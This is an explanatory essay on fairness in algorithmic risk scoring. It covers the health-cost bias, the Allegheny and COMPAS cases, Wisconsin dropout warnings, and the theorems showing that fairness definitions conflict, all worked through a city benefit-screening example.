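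The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The disparity came from what the software predicted, which was a patient's total medical costs. Race was not among its inputs. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

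Costs were a defensible choice because insurers record them carefully, sicker people tend to cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. To find out how much the choice mattered, the team trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. As expected, the cost model was better at identifying expensive patients, and its top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model's.

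The paper also reports a larger rise in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which the trade publication HealthExec reported as the possible effect of correcting the software. That figure comes from a simulation in which the team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%. One reason may be that a count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so this better label is still an imperfect measure of health.

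The software's maker later confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The company and the researchers then built a version that predicted a mixture of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (HealthExec gives 84%). These results come from a test of a retrained model and don't show which patients benefit most from the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume it is those with the greatest needs.

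### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant offends while on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy on the observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most. If judges detained defendants who would not have offended, the records do not show the mistake.

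The city would have the same problem. In the example of 1,000 applications, 120 of the 700 that it lets through contain an error, but a real city that checks only the 300 flagged applications would not know this. It would find 180 errors and 120 false alarms, so it would know that its precision is 60%, but it could not work out its detection rate or its accuracy. If the other 700 applications were all in order, its detection rate would be 100% and its accuracy 88%. If every one of them contained an error, the figures would be about 20% and 18%.

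Statisticians can narrow these ranges by assuming that people whose outcomes are missing resemble others with the same recorded attributes. That assumption is doubtful if a judge noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. Liu and colleagues also work out what can be concluded without it. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes identify an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The city can address the problem more simply by checking a random sample of the applications it doesn't flag. This takes staff time and puts some honest applicants through a check for the sake of measurement, but it's much easier to defend than releasing defendants at random.

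### The Allegheny screening tool

A single system can have all three faults. Since 2016, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights organisation, in *The Devil is in the Details*.

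The county wants to know whether a child is in danger. The tool estimates the probability that the county will take the child into foster care within two years, so it forecasts the county's own actions. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal. The score can therefore help cause the removal that later counts as evidence that it was accurate. The developers also trained the model on reports that staff had already chosen to investigate. A forecast of removal also doesn't show whether the family needs an investigation, money or a place in a nursery.

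The auditors also found policy choices in details that look technical. The model scores each child from 1 to 20, but staff see only the highest score in the household or a label that partly depends on it. In the audit's hypothetical family, the five-year-old named in the report scores 5 and a fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18. The whole family counts as high-risk, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrules this. Under that policy, 33% of Black households in the data would have counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children, although staff act on households.

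The developers chose the model largely by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen child whom the county later removed from home higher than a randomly chosen child whom the county did not remove. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by the same amount when they left out every input recording whether someone had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. These inputs count permanently against a family, and the one for juvenile probation applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of others. Because removing the probation records barely reduced accuracy, the county was free to decide whether an old record should count against a family, and it could have debated the question openly.

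The audit mainly concerns a version used in 2021. The county has since replaced it, although the auditors believed that several of the same choices remained. How much such faults matter also depends on how the county uses a score. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the screening tool with Hello Baby, another Allegheny model, which the county uses to offer early support to families. Data of moderate quality are good enough for that purpose, because a mistake doesn't expose a family to investigation and possible separation.

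### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Graduation is close to what the state cared about, so the choice of label was much less of a problem than in the health and child-welfare cases. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14.

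The system sorted pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. It ranked pupils less well across racial groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35, while non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached these White pupils before non-White pupils with the same chance of graduating.

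To estimate whether the warnings helped, the team compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would be the label's effect. Among 1,888 such pupils, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). That is compatible with no benefit or a large one, since five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off, who were not the ones at greatest risk. Perdomo and colleagues also describe an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

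Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help pupils after a warning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores, so this is hard to test. More broadly, the team argues that identifying at-risk pupils was never the main difficulty. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that a pupil's school already indicates much of their risk of dropping out, and five schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

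To support this, they trained one model only on facts about schools and districts, and another that also used facts about each pupil. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated at highest risk, 68% of the first model's group graduated, compared with 61% of the second's. They argue that help that raised graduation rates by five percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group, and that choosing schools rather than pupils would also allow remedies such as smaller classes. The argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. The team acknowledges that choosing by school would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

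### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that failures like these are to be expected from predictive optimisation in general. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies fixed eligibility rules and models that imitate past human decisions.

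Critics of prediction-based decisions object to wrong labels, unrepresentative data and the gap between predicting an outcome and choosing what to do about it. For example, a model of hospital readmissions rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to withhold that care would have endangered them. Critics also object that social outcomes are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between groups in ways that algorithms can't fix, that proper appeals would use up the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour to suit the measure.

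The team collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. They conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimisation to fail on its own terms.

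The evidence justifies asking developers for proof, but it is weaker support for judging the whole category. The paper's eight cases were chosen for their importance, and some of the evidence comes from similar systems or from the paper's own analysis. Almost every label is a proxy to some degree, so showing that a label has this fault doesn't show that the fault is serious.

Researchers also disagree about how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because carrying the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem of this kind. The city's screening comes close, because checking the cleaner's file doesn't change whether it contains an error. But holding the payment changes how the household lives,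 and the score contains no information about that effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including fixed categories of eligibility, simpler models, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

### Human decisions rest on stand-ins too

Defenders of prediction can reply that people who decide without software use the same flawed stand-ins, and use them less consistently. A caseworker infers danger from earlier reports, and a manager infers ability from an interview. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an ethical review that approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives, so not using it would raise ethical problems. This defence depends on how closely foster-care removals track actual danger.

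Direct comparisons between doctors and models give mixed results. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%, so a model with a better label would have done more than the doctors to correct the disparity. However, the doctors were responding to the software's scores, so the comparison did not test their unaided judgement.

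Staff in Allegheny did more to correct their tool. Cheng and colleagues, whose study the ACLU audit cites, found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children was smaller than it would have been if staff had always followed the tool. Some staff disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. Staff also know what the caller said. *Better Together?* (2025) says the developers of a similar tool in another county could not use the text of reports. The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, because nobody can directly observe how much danger each child was in.

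Dressel and Farid, cited by Wang and colleagues, found COMPAS no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. Narayanan (2025, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*) knows of no hiring-software vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance, although audits for bias are common. One video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. But Narayanan thinks traditional interviews are not very effective either, so switching to software may not make an employer's hires much worse.

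In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to comparing software with a lone human. Organisations usually make decisions about jobs, loans and benefits under formal rules, and often have to give reasons and hear challenges, because individuals can be biased and inconsistent. On this view, the city should compare its model with the whole welfare office, including the official who can listen to the cleaner explain why the hours change from week to week.

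## Definitions of fairness that cannot all be met

Even if a city chooses its model's target well, it still has to ask who bears the model's mistakes. In the example of 1,000 applications, the model wrongly holds 120 payments. Applicants in groups A and B could reasonably ask whether those delays are divided fairly between the groups, and researchers have proposed many statistical tests that might settle the question. Some of these tests conflict, so no realistic system can pass them all. Researchers proved this while trying to make sense of a dispute about COMPAS, the tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending.

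### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

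| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above "low", among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored "low", among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored above "low" (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two kinds of error. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher score, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trading as Equivant, relied on the last row, since a higher score was about equally likely to be right for either race. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

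The two sides were describing the same data, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that both patterns hold in it. Chouldechova still found a large imbalance in errors at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that critics had called too low. The exact figures are less certain, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important data problem in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

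COMPAS did worse on Northpointe's kind of test when ProPublica compared men and women. Among people rated high-risk, about 61% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a longer sentence to everyone above the cut-off. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time were one year, then on ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

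### Five definitions

To see what each definition requires, suppose the city's system has a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 60% in both groups. In group A, it flags 100 applications, 60 of them correctly. In group B, where errors are twice as common, it flags 200, 120 of them correctly.

| What must be equal | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications flagged | Equal selection rates | 20% | 40% |
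| False positive rate | Equal error rates | 10% (40 of 400) | 26.7% (80 of 300) |
| Detection rate | Equal error rates | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | Equal precision | 60% | 60% |

*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical or demographic parity, mean that a benefit or burden should reach each group in proportion to its size. This standard suits decisions such as university admissions, where the mix of people chosen may matter in itself. Chouldechova thinks this standard is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor selects the groups at different rates. In the city's case, it would flag 20% of A and 40% of B.

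*Equal error rates*, also called equalised odds, require the false positive rate to be the same in both groups, and the detection rate as well. The idea is that people who behaved alike should face the same chance of being flagged. An applicant in B who filled in the form correctly has done nothing to deserve a greater risk of delay than an applicant in A who also filled it in correctly.

*Equal precision*, or predictive parity, requires that a flag be equally likely to be correct for applicants in every group. If flags were correct more often in B than in A, officials would have a reason to examine flagged applications from B more closely.

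*Calibration* applies the same idea to scores. If scores are calibrated, 35% of applicants with a score of 0.35 made an error, in both A and B. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision at a threshold, because one group's scores may cluster just above the threshold while the other's are far above it.

*Similar treatment of similar individuals* compares people rather than groups. Two cleaners with the same irregular hours should get much the same treatment, whichever group they belong to. Somebody must decide what makes two applicants similar, and most of the moral disagreement is about that decision. There is also a technical difficulty, because a yes-or-no decision will treat some nearly identical people differently, as *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the city holds a payment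 at a score of 0.201 and releases one at 0.199.

The group definitions are all comparative, so a city could satisfy one by treating some people worse. It could equalise its false positive rates by wrongly holding about 67 more payments in A, which would help nobody in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. The applicants whose payments were wrongly held would have a non-comparative complaint, because the city would have delayed their money for no good reason, however it treated everyone else.

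### Why equal precision conflicts with equal error rates

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. It contains pN errors, and the system correctly flags a share of them equal to the detection rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N applications without an error gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate.

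For A this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. For B only the first factor changes, to 0.667, which gives 26.7%. This can happen even if nobody treated B carelessly. Errors are more common in B, so the system flags more people there, and the same proportion of flags is wrong as in A. These wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of error-free applicants.

If the city insists on equal error rates, precision, the share of flags that are right, will differ between the groups. With a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups, 60 of the 120 flags in A would be right (50%), compared with 120 of the 165 in B (73%).

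Chouldechova's theorem generalises this. If two groups have different base rates, a system cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and detection rate in both unless it raises no false alarms, as with a perfect predictor, or detects nothing.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the gap must be. With ProPublica's counts, if precision and detection rates had been equal for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also gave scores above "low" to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72%, against 52% of the white defendants who reoffended). So some disparity can be defended as mathematically unavoidable, but not necessarily all the disparity in a given system.

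### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a flag. The three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same for people who don't. The last two correspond to equal error rates. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

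The reason fits into a few lines. Let y be the average score of applications with an error and x the average score of those without, and suppose that each is the same in A and B. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is 0.25 in group A and 0.667 in group B. The same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0.

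Each of the two crude models from the earlier example meets a condition that the other fails. The group-only model, which scores everyone in A at 0.2 and everyone in B at 0.4, is calibrated but gives error-free applicants in B twice the score of error-free applicants in A. The group-blind model scores everyone at 0.3, so the averages are equal, but it is not calibrated within either group because 0.3 is too high for A and too low for B.

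Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true probability for every combination of recorded attributes, so better statistics would not remove the conflict. Going back to human judgement would not remove it either, because the proof covers any way of assigning scores, including an experienced official's estimates.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine another pair of definitions. A group's selection rate is

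p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

If both error rates are the same in two groups, the difference between their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (detection rate − false positive rate). The difference in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the detection rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the system flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so it does no better than a lottery. The city could satisfy both definitions by holding a random 30% of payments in each group, and would catch 30% of the errors.

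In one example, a bank picks out promising mortgage applications. A third of the applicants who are experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of those who are young workers would. The bank can select 30% of each group and include 70% of the applicants in each who would repay. It then wrongly selects 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young workers who would not.

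This matters for audits, because inspectors can check selection rates without knowing anybody's true outcome. Bargh and colleagues point out that Dutch investigators often rely on such checks for that reason. A system could pass the check with very unequal error rates, or fail it with equal ones. Inspectors cannot use the proof to decide which of the two definitions to apply in a particular case, or to estimate base rates when nobody has recorded the outcomes.

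### What people believe about the data

Friedler and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to unstated beliefs about data. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as perseverance, from the records used to measure them, such as a score on a university's questionnaire.

Some people assume that "what you see is what you get," meaning that applicants' records closely track their real qualities. If so, a university that treats applicants with similar records alike will also treat applicants with similar qualities alike. Others assume that "we're all equal," meaning that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter and any gap in their records comes from how society shapes or measures people. On that assumption, selecting the same share of applicants from each group prevents discrimination.

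In the city's case, the recorded base rates of 20% and 40% might differ because officials searched B's files more thoroughly. If so, equal selection rates would correct for this. But if errors really are twice as common in B, flagging 150 applications from each group would catch at least 50 error-free applicants in A and miss at least 50 errors in B. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute faced the same problem, because they used arrests to measure reoffending. Their figures would be misleading if police were more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders who had committed the same offences.

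This analysis explains why sensible people choose different definitions, but it doesn't show which belief is true. Rechecking a random sample of old files, without showing officials the applicant's group, would help the city find out whether some groups were searched more than others. Friedler and colleagues also describe another version of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but only because of circumstances that a decision-maker should not hold against them. Rechecking files would not help with that version, because it is a moral position. Both beliefs can also be partly right, in which case the city has to decide how much of a recorded gap to discount.

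### Are these definitions requirements of fairness?

The theorems create a dilemma only if fairness requires meeting all of the conflicting definitions. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it doesn't, using a case in which nobody could complain of unfairness. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

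Suppose twelve people in room 1 hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight hold coins with a 12.5% chance. In room 2, ten people hold coins with a 60% chance and ten hold coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but the algorithm's error rates still differ between the rooms.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
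|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads that the algorithm missed | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The coins in room 2 are closer to even, so their flips are harder to predict. The algorithm reads every label the same way, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Yet it violates all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers except calibration. He concludes that only calibration could be a necessary condition of fairness, but allows that violating the others may be evidence that something is wrong.

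Calibration alone is a weak safeguard, as Hedden accepts. The group-only model is calibrated, yet it can lead the city to hold every payment in B, including those of the 300 applicants who made no error. Calibration can also require a model to use group membership when nothing else in the file is informative. Hedden would then rather give up blindness to the group than calibration. Sharad Goel, in the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, also says that calibration does little to ensure equitable decisions, and warns that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

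Hedden acknowledges that the rooms, unlike race, have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues disagree, arguing that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a result about coins may not apply to people. Hertweck (2023) summarises their paper in *People are not coins*.

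Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. Whether this principle supports equal false positive rates depends on what justifies holding a payment. If only a real error does, the error-free applicants in A and B are equal in the relevant respect, and the principle supports equal rates. If a high enough probability of error does, applicants with the same probability should be treated alike, and the city's unequal rates may be acceptable. Hedden's argument is about predictions and does not settle which justification is right. He suggests that changing how people act on a prediction, perhaps with different thresholds for different groups, may be the remedy for an unjust result.

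### Coming close to equality

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people would call a system unfair over a gap of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to count the combinations of rates that satisfy the formula for two groups when small gaps are allowed in false positive rates, missed cases and precision. With no gaps allowed, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With gaps of up to ten percentage points, they found 199,314. With gaps of up to five points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by as much as 20 points, the gap between A and B.

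They then looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets, allowing 30% of the people selected to be false positives. In New York data on travel times, with a gap of 21 points between racial groups, acceptable selections existed if between 5% and 55% of people were selected. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset with a 45-point gap between the sexes, they existed only if 5% to 10% were selected. For two comparisons of Ukrainian exam results, with gaps of 6 and 18 points, there were none. Satisfying all the criteria is even harder for groups defined by both race and sex, because base rates usually differ more between smaller groups.

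These results do not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove that the closer predictions come to meeting their conditions, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the predictions to perfect. But the results are less encouraging than they look, because the search for suitable lists used people's actual outcomes. It shows that an acceptable list exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer to a usable method. They adjust an existing model's outputs to satisfy equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision as nearly as possible, and report little loss of performance in their experiments.

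Whether the gap is acceptable also depends on how people measure it. If the city flags only 75 applications, with the same 60% precision in both groups, detection falls to 15% and the false positive rates fall to 2.5% in A and 6.7% in B, which is within a five-point tolerance. Yet an error-free applicant in B is still 2.7 times as likely as one in A to have a payment held. Someone must decide whether to judge the gap by the difference or the ratio, and how large a gap is acceptable when a held payment means a month without benefit. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that people can build responsible systems even when definitions of fairness are theoretically inconsistent. That seems right, but choosing a tolerance still requires a judgement about fairness.

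### Looking beyond the single decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that all this work judges a decision in isolation from what comes before and after it. Green calls this formal fairness and illustrates its limits with a perfect risk score. Such a score would meet both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's and pass every test of error, so its results would look fair. But using it would still put a larger share of Black defendants in jail before trial, because past and present discrimination has created conditions in which they are more likely to reoffend.

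Green instead proposes a substantive approach, which tries to reduce the inequalities that lead to a decision and the harm that an unfavourable one causes. In university admissions, this would mean giving Black and white children more equal schooling and creating more ways to live well without a degree. Both changes would make it matter less whether a university treats all applicants by one standard or favours disadvantaged ones.

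The city could apply both ideas. If applicants in B make more mistakes because the form assumes regular working hours, a better form might bring their error rate closer to A's and so reduce the mathematical conflict. The city could also keep paying people while it checks their files. The false positive rates would remain unequal, but a false positive would harm an applicant much less.

This approach escapes the theorems by changing the conditions that make them a problem in practice, and it should often come first. But a judge must still decide what to do with the defendant in court this morning, and the city must still set a threshold until the new form works. The officials who run a screening system may have no power over the form, the benefit rules or the labour market. Some decisions, such as whether to remove a child from a dangerous home, will have high stakes however well a government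 designs them. In those cases, the people in charge still have to choose which inequality in errors they can defend to those who bear it.

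## Accuracy against fairness: when one costs the other, and how much

Suppose the city decides it cannot defend its unequal false positive rates, 10% in group A and 26.7% in group B. It lowers B's rate to 10% by setting a stricter threshold for that group, which reduces correct flags in B from 120 to 60 and wrong flags from 80 to 30.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% |
| Errors found | 180 | 120 |
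| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 70 |
| False positive rate in A and B | 10% and 26.7% | 10% and 10% |
| Detection rate in A and B | 60% and 60% | 60% and 30% |

The change lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but the city finds a third fewer errors. In return, 50 fewer people wait for money that the city owes them. The weighted total of mistakes rises from 600 to 790 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but falls from 360 to 320 if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. In the second case, the fairer system is also the better one. The first threshold was then too low given the city's own values, and the stricter one happened to correct part of the mistake.

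The change also closes one gap between the groups by opening another. The system now finds 60% of the errors in A and 30% of those in B. Applicants in B may not mind, because they face fewer checks. But if the system were offering help with the form, people in B who needed it would be half as likely to get it as those in A.

### Why a constraint may cost nothing

A fairness requirement rules out some of the models that engineers could otherwise use. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes this in terms of sets. Let H be all the models the engineers could build from their data, and let H_C be the ones that meet the requirement. Loss is whatever measure of error the engineers want to minimise. Every model in H_C is also in H, so

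lowest loss in H_C ≥ lowest loss in H.

The best model in a smaller set can at most equal the best in the larger set that contains it. This is true of any constraint, not only fairness constraints. But it applies only when the measure and the data are fixed, and it compares only the best model in each set. Engineers who haven't found the best model can add a constraint and still get a more accurate one, and engineers who collect better data are choosing from a different H.

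The inequality also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, and the loss may be zero. Fazelpour defines a set of models, H_A, whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. If any of them meets the fairness requirement, meeting it lowers accuracy by no more than that margin. There are often many models in H_A, which researchers call model multiplicity. These models make about the same number of mistakes, but about different people. The auditors of Allegheny's child-welfare tool found an example, a version without juvenile probation records that was almost as accurate.

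*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) quotes Black and colleagues (2024), who say that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy". They think finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than the first attempt.

This search matters in practice because of US employment law. If a selection procedure disadvantages one protected group much more than others, the employer must show that the procedure relates to the job and that the business needs it. Even then, as Liu and colleagues summarise the law, the procedure is unlawful if another one, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. According to Cofone, courts and agencies have said that the alternative must be equally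 or comparably effective. If fairer models were always less accurate, an employer could therefore defend almost any model, but model multiplicity weakens that defence.

People can still disagree about what "equally effective" means. Suppose another version of the city's system makes the same flags as before in A, but 100 correct and 60 wrong flags in B. B's false positive rate falls from 26.7% to 20%, and overall accuracy is still 76% because the 20 extra misses cancel out the 20 fewer false alarms. But the city finds 160 errors instead of 180. A court that measured effectiveness by accuracy would call the two versions equally effective, while the official responsible for recovering overpayments would disagree.

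### The frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. If a system is off the frontier, its owner can make it fairer without making it less accurate, until it reaches the frontier, where any further gain in fairness reduces accuracy.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) show in *Algorithm Design* that the frontier's shape depends on the information the algorithm receives. They call an algorithm more accurate if it lowers the error in both of two groups, and fairer if it narrows the gap between the two errors. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under the algorithm that is best for it. Otherwise they are group-skewed, and the same group has the lower error whichever group the designer favours.

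One example of balanced inputs is a lender's record of how often applicants have moved house. Frequent moves might be a good sign among high earners, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low earners, who move after evictions. The lender can interpret moves in the way that suits either group, making predictions better for that group and worse for the other. With balanced inputs, a design that makes both groups' errors worse is never on the frontier.

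Skewed inputs are more troublesome. In an example from the paper, a test gives each person a high or low score, and half of each group qualify for a benefit. Following the test gives the right answer for 75% of one group and 67% of the other, and is the best policy for both. Now let w be the chance of approval after a high score minus the chance after a low score. The two groups' errors are

1/2 − w/4 and 1/2 − w/6, which leaves a gap of w/12.

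When the designer follows the test completely (w = 1), the error rates are 25% and 33%. The gap disappears only when w = 0, which means ignoring the test and getting half of the decisions wrong in both groups. Most people would reject that, but in an experiment by Fisman and colleagues (2007), which Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everybody with less. In the published version of their paper, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that lowering accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

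If the algorithm can also use group membership, the designer can keep following the test in the second group and add mistakes only in the first, until both groups have an error rate of 33%. This helps nobody, but it doesn't increase the worse-off group's error. Liang and colleagues prove that, when group membership is among the inputs, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error everywhere on the frontier. A rule against using group membership can therefore hurt the group it was meant to protect.

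In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that every rule on the frontier for yes-or-no decisions applies a threshold to people's probability of success, and that each group may need a different threshold. They allow the decision-maker to value the four possible outcomes in almost any way, and they measure fairness by the average benefit or harm of the decisions to people in each group. The city's stricter threshold for B is a rule of this kind. Under it, an applicant in B may go through while an applicant in A with the same score is held.

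Banning separate thresholds for different groups may not prevent them. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing fairness algorithm on US census income data without giving it data on group membership. Its decisions still came close to those of separate thresholds. This is possible when other facts in the data reveal a person's group.

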